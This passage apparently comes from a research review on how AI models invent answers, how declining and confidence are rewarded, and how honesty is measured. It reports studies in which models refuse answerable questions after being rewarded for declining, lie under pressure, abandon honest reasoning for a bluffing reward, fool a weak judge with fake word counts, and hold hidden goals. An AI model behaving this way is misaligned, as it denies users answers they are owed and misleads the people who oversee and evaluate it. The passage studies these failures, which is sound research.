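The scoring rule can also serve as a training reward, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. This works better the more cleanly the model's confidence separates what it has learned from what it has not. In the example with 100 questions, the separation was sharp, and the model lost only 3 of 69.5 right answers by declining, a false rejection rate of about 4%.

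Now suppose the model's confidence is accurate but spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If it answers only when its confidence is above the target t, it gets a fraction (1 − t)²/2 of all questions wrong and declines a fraction t² of the questions it would have answered correctly.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Wrong answers, share of all questions | False rejections, share of questions it would have got right |
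|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3.1% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.5% | 81% |

A harsher penalty moves this model down the table without adding to its knowledge. Lowering both error rates at once requires more knowledge or a clearer internal sign that knowledge is missing. The same tension appears in real training. When Ahmed and colleagues taught vision models to decline, the models also refused more of the valid images.

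Another kind of reward asks the model to state its confidence. Kalai and colleagues point to work by Damani and colleagues (2025) that trains models to reason about their uncertainty with something richer than a right-or-wrong reward. A standard way to score a stated confidence q is to subtract its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

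The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals its probability of being right. A guess that is right half the time earns 0.25 on average if the model states 50% confidence, and 0 if it states 100%. But a guess never has a negative expected reward if the model states its confidence accurately, so this rule does not by itself train a model to decline. A reader or a program can set a threshold on the stated confidence, but this helps only if that confidence stays accurate on questions unlike those in training.

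Training a model on the missing facts is not a fully reliable fix. Kalai and colleagues cite a finding by Gekhman and colleagues that further training on new information can at first reduce hallucinations and later increase them.

### Standings on a test that penalises wrong answers

Some benchmarks now subtract points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including business, law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer scores zero. The penalty of 1 for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence target of 50%.

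When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise since 2025 understates the improvement. Across 86 models, scores on the published and secret questions differ by only 0.2 points on average, which suggests that models have gained little from seeing the published ones.

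The firm also reports a *hallucination rate*, which it defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, rather than the chance that a given answer is wrong. Combining the published figures gives an approximate breakdown for two of the leading models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
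|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 4.6% | 37% | 11% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the test and would rank well ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon under ordinary grading. With a penalty of 1, Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher, and with a penalty of 3, Claude Fable 5.1 scores barely above zero. The last column is hypothetical, since either model might have declined more often if its instructions had set a target of 75%.

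Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. In an Artificial Analysis ranking from earlier in 2026, which used the older questions, the lowest rate was 17%. A model can easily get a low rate by declining to answer, though. It misses a point on the overall score each time it declines a question it could have answered correctly, but the score doesn't show how often this happens. Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered 37% of the questions, and it may have learned the facts behind some of them.

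## Confabulation, calibration and honesty when information is missing

A model may decline more questions because it is better at detecting that information is missing, or just because it declines more of everything. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, tried to tell the two apart with questions about recordings, only some of which could be answered from the recording.

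They tested Qwen2-Audio, a *speech language model* that answers written questions directly from a recording. As a control, they also tested a cascade, in which Whisper's medium version transcribed the recording and a text model, Qwen2.5, answered from the transcript. If the text model could detect from the transcript that the answer was missing, the recording must have contained enough information to show this, and a failure to make out the speech would not explain Qwen2-Audio's invented answers.

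The first test had 100 questions about synthesised speech, of which 40 had no answer in the recording. With a plain prompt, Qwen2-Audio answered 92.5% of those 40. For example, it named Johann Gutenberg, who died in 1468, as the printer of writings that Luther published in 1521. When the researchers added an instruction to say if the audio lacked the information, the rate fell to 17.5%, but Qwen2-Audio also refused 61.7% of the answerable questions. With the same instruction, the cascade invented answers to 2.5% of the unanswerable questions and refused 6.7% of the answerable ones. The paper's summary compares 92.5% with 2.5%, but those figures come from different prompts. With the same prompt, the rates are 17.5% and 2.5%, or seven questions and one.

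This seemed to show that Qwen2-Audio received the evidence but failed to reason about it. The researchers then ran a second test, with 376 questions about passages that 40 people had read aloud. Of these questions, 235 were unanswerable, but crowdworkers had written them to look answerable. The table shows how often each system invented an answer when the prompt included the instruction to abstain.

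| Unanswerable questions | Speech | Qwen2-Audio | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, written by a model | Synthesised | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Second test, written by crowdworkers | Human | 69.8% | 67.7% |
| Paired subset of the second test | Synthesised | 78.6% | 11.1% |
| Paired subset of the second test | Human | 72.2% | 65.9% |

On human speech, the cascade no longer outperformed Qwen2-Audio. It scored 67.7% against 69.8%, a difference well within the margin of error, but it now refused more answerable questions (11.3% against 0.7%).

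The paired subset explains the change. It has 214 questions, 126 of them unanswerable, each asked about a synthesised and a human recording of the same passage. Switching from synthesised to human speech made no clear difference to Qwen2-Audio, but it raised the cascade's invention rate from 11.1% to 65.9%. Whisper made more mistakes on human speech, such as writing "Ontario" for "Monterey". The study does not show how such mistakes lead to inventions. Perhaps the text model treats a mismatch between the question and the transcript as another transcription error and answers anyway. For Qwen2-Audio, the harder questions seem to have mattered most, because its invention rate rose from 17.5% to 78.6% even though the speech was synthesised in both cases.

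Nesterenko and colleagues conclude that the first result only measured how easy synthesised speech is to transcribe. The paired subset supports a narrower conclusion, because the cascade still did far better than Qwen2-Audio on identical questions when the speech was synthesised. Those recordings therefore contained enough information for a system to abstain, and Qwen2-Audio failed to use it. The two systems contain different language models, which may account for some of the gap. On human speech, the cascade's transcripts are unreliable, so it is no longer a useful control.

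### Ten samples with the same verdict

The researchers also tried to predict which unanswerable questions Qwen2-Audio would answer. One method was *semantic entropy*, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. A program samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. If five of ten answers name Gutenberg in various wordings, three name a second printer and two name a third, the entropy is about 1.03. If all ten name Gutenberg, it is 0. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

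Semantic entropy performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.506. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen question the model answers above a randomly chosen one it declines. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

Semantic entropy failed because the model's behaviour hardly varied. For 92% of the unanswerable questions, all ten samples received the same verdict, usually that the model had invented an answer. If the ten inventions had differed from one another, their entropy would have been high and the method would have worked. Its chance-level performance therefore suggests that the model mostly repeated the same invention. Ten identical inventions have zero entropy, as do ten identical abstentions, so the method cannot distinguish them.

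A probe did better, reaching 0.773 using the activations that Qwen2-Audio computes before it writes its first word. The sample was small, with only 25 of the 235 questions in the group that the model did not answer, and the 95% range runs from 0.67 to 0.86. The figure is also the best of 16 combinations of layer and position, although five others scored above 0.7.

This result does not establish that the model registers the missing evidence. Qwen2-Audio computes its first word from these activations, so they must contain some information about whether it is going to answer. The probe failed on activations from the audio part of the prompt. Nesterenko and colleagues infer that the signal reflects how the model combines the question with the recording, but it could also come largely from the question's wording, since some questions look more answerable than others. A stricter test would take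 questions that the model answers confidently and check whether a probe can separate those with an answer in the recording from those without one.

The researchers trained and tested the probe only on unanswerable questions. They suggest using it to block answers before the model writes them, but it is unknown how often it would wrongly block answers to answerable questions.

### Speech models asked about noise

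In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven speech language models "What does the speaker say in the recording?" about recordings with no intelligible speech. For one recording, Phi-4-Multimodal reported "and subscribe for more videos!" and MiMo-Audio reported "Thank you for watching!" These are the same kind of stock phrase that Whisper writes. GPT-4o-Audio produced a statement about rising tuition costs.

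Qwen2-Audio replied that the speaker says "Kids are talking by the door." This is one of only two sentences that actors speak in RAVDESS, a widely used collection of emotional speech, so the model probably learned it there. Like Whisper's subtitle credits, the sentence is too specific to come from general knowledge of the language.

On the 192 questions of this kind, ten of the eleven models were correct less than 9% of the time, while Llama-Omni2 was correct 99.9% of the time. It is unclear how Zhao and colleagues scored refusals, so these figures can't be read as rates of invention. In their example, they marked only Step-Audio-2's reply, "There is white noise", as correct, yet that model's overall accuracy was 1.6%. Llama-Omni2 falsely replied that it had no access to the recording. If it gives that reply to most such questions, its near-perfect score comes from refusing to answer rather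 than from recognising noise.

### Calibration when the output shows no doubt

When a model's uncertainty shows in its output, repeated samples disagree, and a program can use the level of agreement to estimate the probability that an answer is right. If seven of ten samples give the same date, the program can estimate 70%. That estimate is calibrated if answers with that much agreement are right about 70% of the time, and a user can then decide how much risk to accept. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three attempts, so repeated sampling would show that it was guessing.

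Repeated sampling does not expose an invented answer that the model gives every time. If Qwen2-Audio gives the same unsupported answer in all ten samples, its output implies a probability close to 1 for an answer that is never right. A threshold on agreement between samples cannot remove such answers without also removing supported answers that are just as consistent. The stock phrases that Whisper writes with high confidence cause the same problem.

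If a model's activations contain usable information that its output lacks, developers can use a probe to estimate how likely an answer is to be invented. They would run the probe on many labelled questions, record how often the model invents an answer at each probe score, and show users that frequency. This would calibrate the combined system, but the model's own wording would stay as confident as before. The estimate would hold only for questions similar to the labelled ones, and it would depend on what the labels measure, which was the weakness of the mirage probes.

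Calibration alone is also not enough. Qwen2-Audio invented answers to about 210 of the 235 unanswerable questions in the probe experiment. A program that reported an 89% risk of invention for each question would be perfectly calibrated on that set, but its estimates would not show which questions the model should decline. To be useful, the estimates must also be higher for questions that lead to inventions than for those that don't.

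### Confabulation or hallucination

In medicine, *confabulation* means a false account given sincerely. It is common in Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder usually caused by a lack of vitamin B1. A patient who has spent weeks in hospital may describe going to work the day before. Confabulation also occurs outside memory disorders. People with Anton syndrome, who have lost their sight through brain damage, insist that they can see and describe surroundings that are not there.

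The main argument for preferring *confabulation* to *hallucination* for language models is that a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, and a model answering a question about a birthday isn't perceiving anything. It fills a gap with a plausible date, which is much closer to what the hospital patient does. Mirages resemble Anton syndrome because the model describes an image it does not have and gives no sign that anything is missing.

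There are also arguments against the word *confabulation*. Calling an account sincere, or saying that the speaker has not noticed a gap, suggests a speaker that could deceive or notice, and it is disputed whether language models can do either. In medicine, confabulation is a symptom of damage, whereas a model that transcribes silence as "thank you" may be reproducing its training data exactly. Whether a model fails to register a gap can also be tested. If experiments showed that its activations reliably mark the information as missing, *confabulation* would describe its output poorly.

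False perception may describe invented words in transcription better than confabulation does, because Whisper converts sound to text and has no gap in memory to fill. The closest human parallel is a person who expects to hear someone talking and makes out words in static. The parallel is imperfect because the person experiences hearing, and nothing suggests that Whisper does. Whisper's invented words also come from captions in its training data rather than from a misheard sound.

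Neither term suits a repetition loop, which may contain no false statements. Some machine-learning researchers use *confabulation* more narrowly, for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Semantic entropy can detect these. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave would count, but a sentence that Whisper writes every time would not. Because usage varies, the term a paper uses is weak evidence of the mechanism it reports.

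### What honesty requires

An honest speaker says what they believe, does not imply that they have evidence they lack, and discloses gaps that matter to the listener. A doctor who correctly guesses that a patient has a fracture without opening the scan, then writes "the scan shows a fracture", still misleads the reader about the evidence behind the diagnosis.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test for saying what one believes that keeps it separate from accuracy. They first put pressure on a model to say something false, for example in a press statement, and record its statement S. They then ask about the same fact several times in a neutral way. If the answers agree, that answer counts as the model's belief B. If T is the truth, then

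S ≠ B is a lie

B ≠ T is an inaccuracy

A model can be wrong without lying. Among 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more under pressure.

If the neutral answers conflict, the model has no belief by this definition, so nothing it says on the subject counts as a lie. DeepSeek-V3's conflicting guesses about birthdays would count as "no belief", and Qwen2-Audio's repeated inventions would count as a sincere but false belief, so neither would be a lie. Ren and colleagues meant to exclude hallucinations, and they do not measure omissions either, so their benchmark does not cover the other two requirements.

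It is also hard to establish that a model believes the opposite of what it writes. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie for research on lie detection often do not hold such a belief, which makes earlier results hard to interpret. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to recognise lies, but in unfamiliar situations the trained models barely did better than models that had only received instructions.

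Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, come closer to a case in which a model's output contradicts information in its activations. They trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The reward paid a fixed amount b whenever the model claimed without proof that the goal followed. If the model said that the goal did not follow, it had to list everything that did, and it earned r only if a checker accepted the list. Ignoring changes during training, honesty should survive when

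p × r / b > 1

where p is the share of the model's lists that the checker accepts. The model began with p = 0.77 on the easier puzzles. If r is 1 and b is 0.9, an honest attempt earns 0.77 on average and an unproved claim always earns 0.9, so training favours the bluff.

In all the settings Bottman and Oblomkov tested, no run that started above the threshold ended with collapsed honesty, while most runs that started well below it did. On the easier puzzles, a probe they had trained beforehand could still read the correct answer from the activations of a model whose honesty had collapsed. These puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, so the experiment shows how a reward can make a model's output differ from the answer in its activations, not how a model responds to missing evidence.

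### Four failures, three requirements

The table applies the requirements to the main kinds of failure.

| Failure | Contradicts a belief | Implies evidence the model lacks | Hides a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's text over silence | No separate belief to compare | Yes, because a transcript implies that somebody spoke | Yes |
| Repetition loop | Usually not | Only if repeats pose as new information | Only if the model has run out of material |
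| Mirage | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Guessed fact | Not if repeated guesses differ | Yes, unless the text marks it as a guess | Yes, unless the text marks it as a guess |

For mirages, asking the model separately whether the prompt included an image could settle the unknown entry. A model that answered "no" and described the image anyway would contradict its own answer, while one that answered "yes" would be mistaken about its input. In both cases, the description would mislead the reader about the evidence.

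Loops fit this topic least well because some involve no missing information. A model stuck on a scanned page still has the text in its input, so it has no gap to disclose, whereas a model that pads a list of constellations by repeating one name 41 times does. Disclosure doesn't necessarily end the failure either, since the Gemma 4 model wrote "I am looping" and kept looping.

Guessed facts show how honesty differs from calibration. A model that names a date and adds "I'm about 1% sure" is honest and may be well calibrated, although it will nearly always be wrong. If it leaves out the confidence estimate, its internal probability may be just as accurate, but the reader never learns it.

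### Training models to report their own failures

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report that when training rewards only correct answers, how often a model admits failure depends largely on chance. In their main task, the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They started with a model that had already learned to admit failed attempts, then trained it further, rewarding it only for solving the problem. They repeated this training 20 times with different random seeds. The resulting models all solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

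The admission rate ranged from 19% to 85% when the researchers changed only how the computer divided up the same calculations, which changes the rounding errors. In another test, they inserted a paragraph break where the model usually began its report, and admissions became more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that the attempt was wrong did not make them any more consistent. In that format, admitting failure depended more on the paragraph break than on evidence of the failure.

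Feng and colleagues reduced this variation by penalising the model for drifting from its starting point on failed attempts. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this roughly halved the spread in admission rates, but the model solved fewer problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the spread fell by about two thirds and the model solved slightly more problems. Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same instability.

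Another approach rewards honest reporting separately from the answer. OpenAI researchers trained a model to write a *confession* after its answer, as Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. The reward for the confession depends only on honesty, and confessing to a bad answer does not reduce the reward for the answer. In one task, the model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words. It learned to fool a judge that counted badly by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The same weak judge scored the confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%, presumably because an admission is easier to check than the full answer.

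Confessions fail more often when the model is confused than when it misbehaves deliberately. A model that describes an image it was not given may have nothing in its activations that marks the image as absent, so its confession would have no such signal to draw on. Training also made confessions more definite, often replacing statements of doubt with a clear admission. This change could come from more thorough checking as well as from greater honesty.

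Training a model to admit factual errors can also make it more likely to admit other things. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges, half of them admissions of factual errors. The model then disclosed hidden goals far more often when questioned.

Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" can teach it to say so even when it knows the answer. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, a small model was rewarded whenever it declined to answer a school mathematics problem. Its answers had previously been right about 70% of the time, but when the reward for declining was high enough, it learned to decline at least 80% of the problems, including many it could have answered correctly.

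Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found the same kind of collapse when they gave 1 point for success, c points for a safe fallback and 0 for an error. In a maze task, standard training methods drove the model to choose the fallback every time once c reached 0.3. Near that point, the model succeeds so rarely that training hardly pushes it back. They replaced the average reward with

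(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so training strongly pushes a model that always declines to start trying again. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and successes by 3.1 percentage points. The less cautious model can have solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so the cautious one gave up at least about 15% of the right answers, a modest loss for avoiding nearly nine in ten errors. In these tests, the prompt also specified how careful the model should be, so one model could serve users with different tolerance for mistakes.

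### Honesty in a transcriber

The best argument against applying any of this to Whisper is that a transcriber asserts nothing and only converts sound to text, as a thermometer converts temperature to a number. A broken thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a freezer is wrong, but nobody would call it dishonest. Ren and colleagues' test for lying can't be used on Whisper, because nobody can ask it a neutral question and compare the answer with its transcript.

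Whisper can estimate a 0.9 probability that a clip contains no speech while its decoder writes "thank you", and the user normally sees only the text. This conflict arises partly because OpenAI's software blocks the no-speech token from the transcript. It makes more sense to hold the people who build and sell the tool, rather than the model, responsible for what its transcripts lead users to believe. They decide whether a transcript marks doubtful passages and whether anyone can check it against the original audio, which Nabla's medical tool erased.

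The thermometer comparison is weaker for speech language models. When MiMo-Audio replied to a question about noise with "The speaker says 'Thank you for watching!'", it claimed that the recording contained a speaker. Whisper would have returned only "Thank you for watching!" A reader can judge whether a sentence like MiMo-Audio's implies evidence that does not exist, and whether it mentions that information is missing, without deciding whether the model has beliefs.
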